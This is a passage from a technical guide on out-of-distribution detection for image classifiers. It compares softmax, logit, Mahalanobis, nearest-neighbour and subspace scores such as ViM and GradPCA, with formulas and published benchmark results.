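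A direct test would be to train one architecture with and without pretraining, fine-tune both versions with the same recipe and image size, and repeat with several seeds. Checkpoints saved during training would allow comparisons between networks of equal accuracy. If the conjecture is right, OOD images should produce less unusual activations in the pretrained networks. For example, they might activate more of the features that known objects activate, or produce smaller activation peaks relative to those of ID images.

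Retraining the final layer on plain labels, as Xiong and colleagues did with AugDelete, would help show why MSP performs poorly. The features stay the same, so if MSP recovered, the fine-tuning recipe would be the more likely cause. Otherwise, the features would be. Researchers could also remove the OOD classes from the pretraining data to measure how much of the distance scores' gain comes from having seen those classes before.

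The results that Seleznova and colleagues report support trying a distance score first on a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and including behaviour-based scores among the candidates when the network was trained only on the task. One sentence in their paper recommends geometric methods for lower-quality or non-pretrained networks, but this is the reverse of what they report just before it and is probably a slip.

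### A larger comparison of vision transformers

Müller and Hein come closer to a controlled test. They evaluated 296 vision transformers of the same basic size, all classifying ImageNet. Of these, 222 were pretrained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, with different amounts of augmentation and regularisation, and then fine-tuned at one of two learning rates. The other 74 started from CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions.

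Müller and Hein tested each network on two kinds of OOD data. One is NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, some of them close to ImageNet classes. The other is a set of synthetic images that imitate different types of noise. They call these images unit tests because any good detector should pass them.

With the maximum logit as the score, more accurate networks generally accepted fewer NINCO images, whatever their pretraining data. Müller and Hein found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did no worse than equally accurate networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone. For this score and architecture, that result counts against the conjecture that the general features learned in pretraining suppress the warning signs in the logits. Among the networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88, and stronger augmentation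 tended to improve both.

The type of pretraining mattered much more for the Mahalanobis distance. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, it wrongly accepted fewer than 30% of NINCO images on the best networks, while the maximum logit accepted roughly 45% to 60% on networks with the same pretraining. With CLIP pretraining, feature-based scores commonly accepted more than 90%, even on networks as accurate as the others. The maximum logit was the best score for those networks, so switching to a distance score because the network was pretrained would have made the monitor worse.

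Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training objective is responsible. The objective compares the directions of feature vectors, which may arrange the features in a way that doesn't suit current feature-based scores. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the CLIP networks were also fine-tuned differently, with MixUp in about half of the runs and label smoothing in about half.

### Accurate networks that fail on noise

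Some of the most accurate networks in the study, when combined with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted between 20% and 80% of the synthetic noise images. These networks classified more than 84% of ImageNet test images correctly and often did well on the NINCO photographs. Other networks, with an accuracy of only about 79%, rejected nearly all the noise images.

Most of the difference came from the fine-tuning learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Among the ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 usually led to almost no noise images being accepted. At 0.03, at least 30% were accepted in every case, although accuracy changed little. Stronger weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) during pretraining also helped. Müller and Hein hypothesize that weight decay gives the features a useful structure and that gentle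 fine-tuning preserves it.

All the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k rejected nearly all the noise when scored with the maximum logit. The Mahalanobis distance was better on difficult photographs but could be much worse on inputs that a person would dismiss at a glance. A camera fault can produce such inputs, so a team that relies on the Mahalanobis distance should test it on noise even if it does well on near-OOD photographs.

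Müller and Hein recommend choosing a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k with strong weight decay, preferably the one with the highest pretraining accuracy, and fine-tuning it at a low learning rate. Among networks with strong weight decay and a low fine-tuning learning rate, higher pretraining accuracy correlated with better detection on NINCO (magnitude 0.72). A team that downloads a finished network can't make these choices but may be able to find out how the publisher made them.

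### Pretrained features without fine-tuning

In 2021, Fort and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that pretraining helps. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 96%, and a pretrained BERT model raised the AUROC on a genomics benchmark from 66% to 77%. They compared both results with the best earlier methods, which used different networks, so the gains don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

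Fort and colleagues also used CLIP without fine-tuning it. They gave it the names of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes as possible labels, and it separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 94.8%. CLIP's features can therefore contain useful information about new classes, despite Müller and Hein's poor results with feature distances. But this method requires the names of the new classes in advance, which the operator of a monitor seldom has.

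Müller and Hein also measured the Mahalanobis distance on their ImageNet-21k networks before any fine-tuning on ImageNet. The best network accepted about 40% of NINCO images, better than any score on the CLIP or ImageNet-1k networks. Fine-tuning improved the result every time. Without fine-tuning, the networks always failed on noise, accepting 40% to 90% of the synthetic images.

More recent networks have narrowed the gap on photographs. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used DINOv3, a family of pretrained vision transformers, with its weights unchanged. They computed a single mean and spread for the features of all the ID images, ignoring the class labels, and scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean. The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of network.

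| ID and OOD images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 and two near-OOD sets, averaged | 70.7% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

The larger networks were much better at near-OOD detection and slightly worse on house numbers. A second label-free detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and is more elaborate than the Mahalanobis distance. With the large network, it reached 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, close to Fort and colleagues' result with fine-tuning. On ImageNet-200, the two detectors differed by nine points with the small network and by half a point with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve.

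That conclusion applies only to their two detectors, both of which use features. They did not test softmax confidence, so their results support the claim that better features help distance scores but do not show whether MSP gets worse. Their OOD images were all photographs, so these networks were not tested on the kind of noise on which Müller and Hein's networks failed before fine-tuning.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) compares MSP with distance scores on a DINO network, using specialised datasets and OOD images from other domains. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve with ID images as the positive class, so its numbers are not comparable with AUROC values.

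| ID dataset | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images of the colon | 95.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Satellite images | 86.1% | 97.1% | 85.1% |
| Clothing | 69.1% | 96.6% | 95.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance does best on all three datasets, by 28 points on clothing. Nearest neighbours score slightly below MSP on satellite images, where their results also varied widely between runs. These figures favour the Mahalanobis distance for DINO features, but we can't tell from them whether pretraining made MSP worse, because there is no matching task-only network to compare against.

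The choice of detector depends on more than whether a network is pretrained. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that no single method performed consistently across several pretrained models, and links the differences to measurable properties of the features, such as how many dimensions the in-distribution data effectively occupy. The Mahalanobis distance is a good first choice for a DINO network or one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while the maximum logit is a better starting point for a fine-tuned CLIP network.

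## Building a distance detector from a network's features

Building a distance detector takes one pass over the training images to compute their features, and no further training of the network. A Mahalanobis detector stores only the means and spread of those features, while a nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors themselves.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned the Mahalanobis distance into a score for trained classifiers. The procedure has three steps:

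1. Run the training images through the network and collect each feature vector h with its class label.
2. Compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, then compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

In symbols, the squared distance to class k and the score are

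Dₖ(h) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

S(x) = −minₖ Dₖ(h)

The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where the training features vary a lot. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common for this class, and the second is four standard deviations away.

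The same sum works for thousands of correlated features once we describe them along the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions in which they vary independently:

Dₖ(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ² / λᵢ

The sum runs over the directions, aᵢ is the difference from the class mean along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance in that direction.

All classes share one covariance matrix, partly because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, too few to give an invertible matrix of its own. Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also have features with quite different distributions. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as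 the softmax classifier. That result supports using the class means, but it is little evidence of the shape of the clusters, which matters more for detection.

Their best results relied on two additions. The first alters each input slightly to reduce its distance, much as ODIN alters inputs to raise confidence. The second combines distances from several layers. The table shows what each contributed for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as OOD data.

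| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| With altered inputs | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| With both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The plain distance beat MSP but not ODIN. Most later papers use only the last hidden layer, so the 99% figure does not apply to their version of the Mahalanobis distance.

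Lee and colleagues' method can also add a new class without retraining the network. When an operator collects images of the class, the method computes the class mean and updates the shared covariance.

### Deep nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assumptions about the shape of the clusters. Their detector divides each training feature vector by its length and stores the result:

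z = h / ‖h‖

It does the same for a new input, then finds the Euclidean distance rₖ from the resulting vector to the k-th closest stored vector. The score is −rₖ.

With k = 1, a single odd training image would make everything near it look familiar. A larger k avoids this by requiring many training images nearby. But if k exceeds the number of stored images in a class, the k-th neighbour comes from another class, and ordinary members of the class look unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

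The detector does not need the whole training set. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, they lowered k from 1,000 to 10, because the tenth neighbour in the sample is about as far away as the thousandth in the full set. FPR95 was 54.3% with the sample and 54.7% with the full set.

On the same ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 87.4% and an AUROC of only 55.5%, while nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 84.4%. The energy score's FPR95 of 58.4% was worse than that of nearest neighbours, but its AUROC of 86.2% was better. Nearest neighbours had the lower average FPR95 only because of Textures, where they accepted 10.9% of the OOD images and energy accepted 53.7%. Energy accepted fewer of the plant and animal photographs and fewer images from both scene collections.

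### Memory and speed

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 class means and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, which is about 6.2 million numbers, or 25 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing the features of all 1.28 million training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes, and a 1% sample takes about 105 megabytes.

Seleznova and colleagues timed several detectors on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The timings include loading the images and running the network. The figures are in images per second for a ResNetV2-50.

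| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2,831 | 475 |
| Mahalanobis | 2,538 | 376 |
| GradPCA | 2,654 | 128 |
| Nearest neighbours | 449 | 89 |

Nearest-neighbour search was the slowest method for Seleznova and colleagues, even though they stored only 10,000 training vectors and used k = 10. Sun and colleagues found it faster than the Mahalanobis distance, which took 35.8 milliseconds per image. Their neighbour search took 10.3 milliseconds with all the ImageNet features and 7.0 with a 1% sample of them, the same time as MSP.

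These differences probably come mainly from the code. Comparing one input with 10,000 stored vectors takes about 20 million multiplications, while a ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion to process the image. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library built for fast neighbour search. The Mahalanobis distance also needs about 4 billion multiplications if the program applies Σ⁻¹ separately for each of 1,000 classes. A program can get the same score with about 6 million by finding a matrix A with AᵀA = Σ⁻¹, multiplying the features by it once, and comparing the result with the stored vectors Aμₖ by Euclidean distance. Neither score has to slow a monitor much, but a team should time its own implementation before ruling one out.

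### Subtracting what the classes have in common

The Mahalanobis distance often does poorly on near-OOD inputs because it adds up distances along too many directions in feature space. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The OOD images differed from ID images in the 120 directions of greatest variance but looked like them in the rest.

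The uninformative directions still contribute to the sum. If the features are Gaussian, each direction adds 1 on average for an ID input, with a variance of 2. A thousand directions therefore add about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. If an OOD input adds an extra 16 in one direction, as the point (0, 2) did, the increase is too small to stand out from that variation.

Relative Mahalanobis distance removes most of it. Ren and colleagues fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance D₀ to its centre:

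Rₖ(h) = Dₖ(h) − D₀(h)

The score is −minₖ Rₖ(h). The class means coincide in a direction that does not distinguish the classes, and both Gaussians have the same variance there, so their contributions cancel. The second Gaussian is wider in a direction that separates the classes, because it also spans the gaps between class means, so subtracting D₀ removes less.

The table gives AUROCs for networks that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch. In the genomics benchmark, the classifier labels DNA sequences by the bacteria they come from, and the OOD sequences come from other bacteria.

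| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomics | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The correction scored between 1 and 16 points higher than the plain distance, but only slightly higher than MSP. It helped more on pretrained networks without fine-tuning, where the largest gain was from 75.5% to 92.0% on a test of requests to a chatbot. After fine-tuning, it often made little difference, and on a vision transformer it lowered the score by about a point. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed many of the uninformative features.

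In the genomics network, a geometric score also got worse as the network improved. Early in training, the network classified 82.2% of test sequences correctly and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 66.2%. By the end, accuracy had risen to 85.7% and the AUROC had fallen to 53.1%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. Training a classifier for longer can therefore make a working distance detector fail, even with the same architecture and data.

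The subtraction can hide inputs that are unusual in a direction that does not distinguish the classes, because Dₖ and D₀ both rise and the increases cancel. That may explain why, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, the relative distance accepted more of the surface patterns in Textures on several networks. With DINOv2 features, for example, the share accepted rose from 30% to 42%.

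### Removing the length of the features

Feature length can dominate both kinds of distance. Suppose the stored features of a class are (3, 0) and (12, 0). A familiar image with features (16, 0) is 4 units from the nearer one, and an unfamiliar image with features (3, 3) is 3 units away, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar. Once we divide every vector by its length, the familiar image is at distance 0 and the unfamiliar one at about 0.77.

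Sun and colleagues normalise the features before searching for neighbours, so that feature length doesn't affect the distances. On an ImageNet network trained with a supervised contrastive loss, normalising lowered FPR95 by 61 points. ID features in that network were longer than OOD features, so without normalisation the ID features were far apart from one another.

Differences in feature length distort the Mahalanobis distance through the shared covariance. Classes with longer features tend to spread more widely, so the shared covariance makes the distance too small for inputs with short features. Suppose one class has a variance of 0.25 in some direction and another class of the same size has a variance of 4. The shared variance is 2.125. An input 2 units from the first class's mean in that direction should add 16 to the distance, but with the shared variance it adds only 1.9.

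In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found this pattern in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly. Inputs with short features got small distances whether they were ID or OOD. Detection improved when they lengthened the features of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. To fix this, they divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and do the same for each new input. On the hand-checked NINCO photographs, this lowered the network's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%.

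They repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets:

| Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% |

Normalising improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. The largest change was on a ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, where FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. The other three networks got worse by less than 3 points. Two of these were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian model predicts, so normalising had little to correct.

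The normalised distance also beat nearest neighbours by 14 points on average, although both use normalised features. Sun and colleagues had found nearest neighbours far ahead of the Mahalanobis distance, but in their main comparison, on an ordinary ResNet-50, only the neighbour score included normalisation as part of the method. This difference cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because on their contrastive network nearest neighbours also had an FPR95 25 points lower than SSD+, a Mahalanobis detector that normalises its features. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another.

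Normalisation largely removes two weaknesses that vision transformers showed in earlier tests. The first was a failure to reject synthetic noise. Müller and Hein count a noise test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of the images. On three networks, the unnormalised distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests, while the normalised distance passed them all. Images with a single colour or little variation activate the network weakly, which gives them short feature vectors. The second weakness was poor performance on fine-tuned CLIP networks. On all three that Müller and Hein tested, the normalised distance had a lower average FPR95 than the maximum logit, so it is worth trying on such a network before settling on a logit score.

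An operator can check for this problem without any OOD data. Müller and Hein drew random feature vectors from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real feature vectors. In SwinV2-B, the real lengths varied much more, both between classes and within them. They also counted the classes that had false alarms. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the unnormalised distance rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the normalised distance from 728. If false alarms fell at random on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, about 920 classes would have at least one, so the alarms were concentrated in some classes even with the normalised distance.

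Normalising also discards the length of the feature vector, so an input whose features point in a familiar direction but are three times too long becomes indistinguishable from a typical member of the class. The averages suggest that normalising still helps more than it hurts on most networks.

### How much the network matters

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* examines which properties of a network's features make the Mahalanobis distance work. It tests 22 vision transformers from seven families, including DINOv2, CLIP and ordinary ViTs, with ImageNet as the ID data and the same five OOD datasets that Müller and Hein used. The average FPR95 of the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%, and accuracy predicted it poorly. A large ViT and a large network from the EVA02 family had similar accuracies of 83.6% and 84.8%, but their FPR95 was 25.3% and 37.0%.

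The study links these differences to two measurements that need only ID data. Local intrinsic dimensionality is the number of directions in which the features spread within a small neighbourhood. On a flat sheet of points, doubling the radius of a neighbourhood takes in about 2² = 4 times as many points, so the dimension is 2. In an m-dimensional cloud, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2ᵐ. The study estimates m at each point from the distances r₁ to rₖ to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 50, and averages over the dataset:

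m = −1 / [(1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / rₖ)]

The within-class spectral slope describes how unevenly the features vary around their class means. The study sorts the within-class variances λᵢ from largest to smallest, fits a straight line to log λᵢ against i, and uses the line's slope, s, as the measure. A steep slope means a few directions hold most of the variation.

Networks with a smaller product m|s| generally had lower error rates. The earlier two-feature example gives some intuition for why the slope matters. With variances of 4 and 0.25, a difference of length 2 can have a squared distance from 1 to 16, depending on its direction. If both variances are 1, the squared distance is always 4. Very uneven variances therefore make the scores of ID inputs vary more, which makes OOD inputs harder to distinguish from them.

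The study then changes the geometry by dividing each feature vector by a power of its length:

φ(h) = h / ‖h‖^β

The new length is ‖h‖ to the power 1 − β. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, β = 1 is ordinary normalisation, and β = 0.5 turns lengths of 4 and 100 into 2 and 10. Negative values exaggerate differences in length. The best value varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, so the study chooses β for each network from ID data. It computes m|s| for values of β between −2 and 2 and picks the β at the curve's most pronounced peak or trough inside that range.

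The table gives average FPR95 for some of the networks. "Chosen β" is the value this rule selects.

| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β | Relative, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ViT, fine-tuned | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned in two stages | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% | 32.5% |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 33.8% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| Large EVA02, fine-tuned | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
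| EVA02, not fine-tuned | 53.4% | 44.6% | 40.6% | 44.0% |
| Average over 21 networks | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% | 38.3% |

Ordinary normalisation supplies most of the average gain, and choosing β adds only 0.4 points. Choosing β is more useful because it can protect networks like the large ViT, where normalisation hurts performance. On the large EVA02, however, the chosen β did worse than both fixed values.

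The rule is also harder to justify than the comparison between networks. Across networks, a smaller m|s| goes with better detection, but within one network the rule usually picks the β that makes m|s| largest. According to the study, the two relationships need not agree. It links both to how much the scores vary among ID inputs, but this link is partly empirical, so a team should treat the chosen β as a candidate to test.

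### Unstable covariance estimates

The inverse covariance matrix magnifies errors in the smallest variances. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 0.01 and an input differs from its class mean by 0.2. That direction should add 0.04/0.01 = 4 to the squared distance. If the variance estimated from the training sample is 0.0025, it adds 16 instead, and the detector may flag an ordinary image. If the features do not vary at all in some direction, the matrix has no inverse. This always happens when there are fewer training images than features. Neural collapse, which pulls the features of each class towards their mean, can make the matrix nearly non-invertible even with plenty of images.

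A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. Adding 0.01 in the example changes the two contributions from 4 and 16 to 2 and 3.2, so the estimation error matters much less. But the constant also reduces the contribution of low-variance directions, which can be the useful ones. In the geometry study, the best detection with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k without fine-tuning came mainly from its low-variance directions. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, the useful directions were the high-variance ones. No fixed rule for discarding directions would suit both networks, and the right choice also depends on OOD inputs that the operator has not seen.

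The covariance matrix can fit poorly even when its inverse is stable. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the matrix instead of the features. With ResNet-18 networks, this raised the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

### Unfamiliar inputs inside a familiar cluster

Seleznova and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft inputs whose features imitate those of a training class, but natural photographs can also have features close to those of a training class. In the geometry study, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted between 58% and 84% of the images in SSB-hard, a collection of new classes that closely resemble ImageNet classes, depending on the network. The relative distance was designed for near-OOD inputs but did no better. Averaging the published figures over the 22 networks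 gives 77% for the plain distance and 79% for the relative one. Mislabelled ID images may account for some of these acceptances.

Overlap in the features does not explain all the errors. In Müller and Hein's tests on SwinV2-B, the normalised Mahalanobis distance accepted 62.0% of SSB-hard, while the energy score accepted 47.8%. The network computes its logits from the same features, so those features held information about the new classes that the distance did not capture. On the other four datasets the normalised distance was clearly better than energy, with an FPR95 of 9.7% against 26.3% on one large collection of everyday photographs. A team that expects new classes very close to its own should therefore keep a logit score in the comparison, even if distances perform better on average on its network.

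## Building a subspace detector and choosing among geometric scores

Distance detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images, while subspace detectors measure only how far the input's features extend in directions in which the training features barely extend.

Suppose a network has three features, and the feature vectors of all training images lie in the plane of the first two axes. A new image has the features (3, 0, 4). Its projection onto the plane is (3, 0, 0), which keeps 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length, while the projection of a training image keeps all of it. If the classifier's weights on the third axis are zero, (3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 0) produce the same logits, so they also get the same softmax confidence (MSP) and the same value for every other score computed from the logits.

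Any classifier with more features than classes has directions like the third axis. A ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 ImageNet logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on the logits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers altered images heavily but let the features change only in such directions. The altered images looked unlike anything in the training set, yet the network still classified them with high confidence.

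Subspace detectors also miss some out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose two classes are centred at (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). An input at (1.5, 1.5, 0) lies in the plane through the origin and both centres, so projecting it onto that plane preserves its full length and a subspace detector cannot flag it. A distance detector may flag it because it is 2.1 units from both centres.

### PCA reconstruction error and ViM

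In practice the detector has to find the plane from data, usually by principal component analysis (PCA). It computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix of the training features, then keeps the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U. The reconstruction error is the length of whatever the projection leaves out:

e(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)‖

A larger error means a less familiar input. With μ at the origin, the error for (3, 0, 4) is 4.

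Real training features never lie exactly in a plane, and this causes a problem that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) describe in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. The error grows with the length of the feature vector, and ID features are typically longer. Suppose an ID image has the features (30, 0, 2) and an OOD image has (3, 0, 2). Both errors are 2, although the OOD vector points much further out of the plane. Dividing by the length gives

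r(x) = e(x) / ‖h‖

which is 0.07 for the ID image and 0.55 for the OOD image. According to *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the researchers who proposed this correction still found it too weak alone and combined it with other scores.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the logits. It moves the origin of the feature space to a point where the offsets b drop out of the logits, finds the main subspace of the training features, and takes the part r of a new feature vector that lies outside it. It then treats the length of r as the logit of one extra class:

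z₀ = α‖r‖

ViM(x) = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

A higher ViM score means a less familiar input. The constant α is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones. If those averages are 10 and 2, α is 5. Suppose two images both have an energy score of 10, but their residual lengths are 2 and 4. Multiplying these lengths by α gives virtual logits of 10 and 20, and the ViM scores are 0.5 and 0.99995.

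ViM ranks inputs in the same order as

α‖r‖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

which is the virtual logit minus the energy score. It can therefore flag an input either for a large residual or for weak logits.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on a BiT ResNet trained on ImageNet, where it had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD datasets, against 86.6% for the best alternative. The residual matters most for Textures. On that dataset, a score based only on the angle between the features and the directions that the weights use had an AUROC of 95.5%, higher than any logit or softmax score in the comparison. Scores of that kind did worse on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues argue that telling species apart requires information about individual classes, which the residual length leaves out.

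### GradPCA step by step

GradPCA, by Seleznova and colleagues, computes a subspace from the network's gradients instead of its features. The gradient of an output f(x) lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output. In a well-trained classifier, images of one class tend to have similar gradients, a pattern known as neural tangent kernel alignment. The gradients of ID images therefore lie near a subspace with about one direction per class.

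The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a single output f(x), such as the largest logit, and the weights for which to compute gradients. The default is the weights of the last hidden layer.
2. Average the gradients of the training images in each class, subtract the overall mean gradient ḡ from each average, and make the K results the columns of a matrix G.
3. Compute the K × K matrix GᵀG and its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. Keep the largest eigenvalues until they add up to 99% of the total.
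4. Convert each remaining eigenvector into a direction in gradient space, uᵢ = Gvᵢ / √λᵢ.
5. For a new input, subtract ḡ from the gradient, project the result onto the directions uᵢ, and compute the score

s(x) = ‖projected gradient‖ / ‖centred gradient‖

The detector flags the input if s(x) is below a threshold. If (3, 0, 4) were a centred gradient and the plane were the subspace, s(x) would be 3/5, or 0.6.

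The small matrix in the third step makes the method computationally practical. Ordinary PCA would need the eigenvectors of GGᵀ, which has a trillion entries for a million weights. For ten classes, GᵀG has 100 entries. If GᵀGv = λv, multiplying both sides by G gives GGᵀ(Gv) = λ(Gv). So Gv is an eigenvector of the large matrix, and dividing it by √λ gives it length 1.

Seleznova and colleagues use a ratio because earlier work found the angle between a vector and its projection more informative than the length of the residual. They describe the default output as the largest logit in one passage and the average of the logits in another, so a team reproducing the method should check the released code.

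### When a subspace can reveal novelty

Their theory covers any map h from inputs to vectors, including features and gradients. Let S be the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over the ID distribution. As an earlier section explained, an input with any component outside the range of S is certain to be OOD, provided h is continuous there. A real detector has only an estimate Ŝ from a sample, so Seleznova and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates error. Suppose S has rank K, its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is λ, and Ŝ differs from S by at most ε in the spectral norm, meaning that no direction's value is off by more than ε. An input is then certain to be OOD if the share of its squared length inside the estimated subspace is below

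1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.78. The input (3, 0, 4) has a share of 0.36, so it qualifies. The limit falls to zero when ε reaches a third of λ, and the theorem gives no guarantee for larger ε.

An operator usually can't apply this guarantee directly, because λ and ε depend on the true ID distribution. Real features also vary at least slightly in most directions, so S rarely has exactly the low rank the theorem assumes. In practice, the operator sets the threshold using held-out ID data, as for any other score.

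Seleznova and colleagues also prove a necessary condition. A subspace detector can detect something only if

rank(S) < dimension of the space that h(x) can reach over all inputs

If ID inputs span every direction that any input can reach, projecting an input onto their subspace leaves its length unchanged.

Logits fail this condition. Training gives each class its own large logit, so a three-class network produces ID logits along three axes, which together span the whole three-dimensional space. In some networks, the logits of every input add up to nearly the same number, which confines ID logits to K − 1 dimensions. But OOD logits have the same constraint because they come from the same weights, so ID logits still leave no direction unused that OOD logits could occupy.

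The last hidden layer can have far more dimensions than there are classes, and gradients have even more. Seleznova and colleagues argue that the extra dimensions make it harder for an OOD input to produce gradients like those of ID data, even if an attacker designs the input to do so. A natural OOD image may still have a gradient close to the ID subspace, and the theorems don't rule this out.

### Why training features lie near a subspace

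Neural collapse explains why the last hidden layer often has the required structure. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020, after observing the last phase of training in many classifiers. *MahaVar* (2026) lists its four properties:

- The features of each class gather at the class mean.
- After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two.
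- The weights of each class point in the same direction as its centred mean.
- The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the centred means are the corners of an equilateral triangle, so they lie in a plane and each pair has a cosine of −1/2. In general, if every training image had exactly the features of its class mean, a training set with K classes would contain only K different feature vectors. After centring, these vectors add up to zero, so they span K − 1 dimensions, and the overall mean can add one more. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so complete collapse on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would leave at least 502 directions empty.

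The third property means that the weights have no component in those directions either. Complete collapse would therefore reproduce the opening example, in which ID images have no residual and no logit score can measure the residual of other images.

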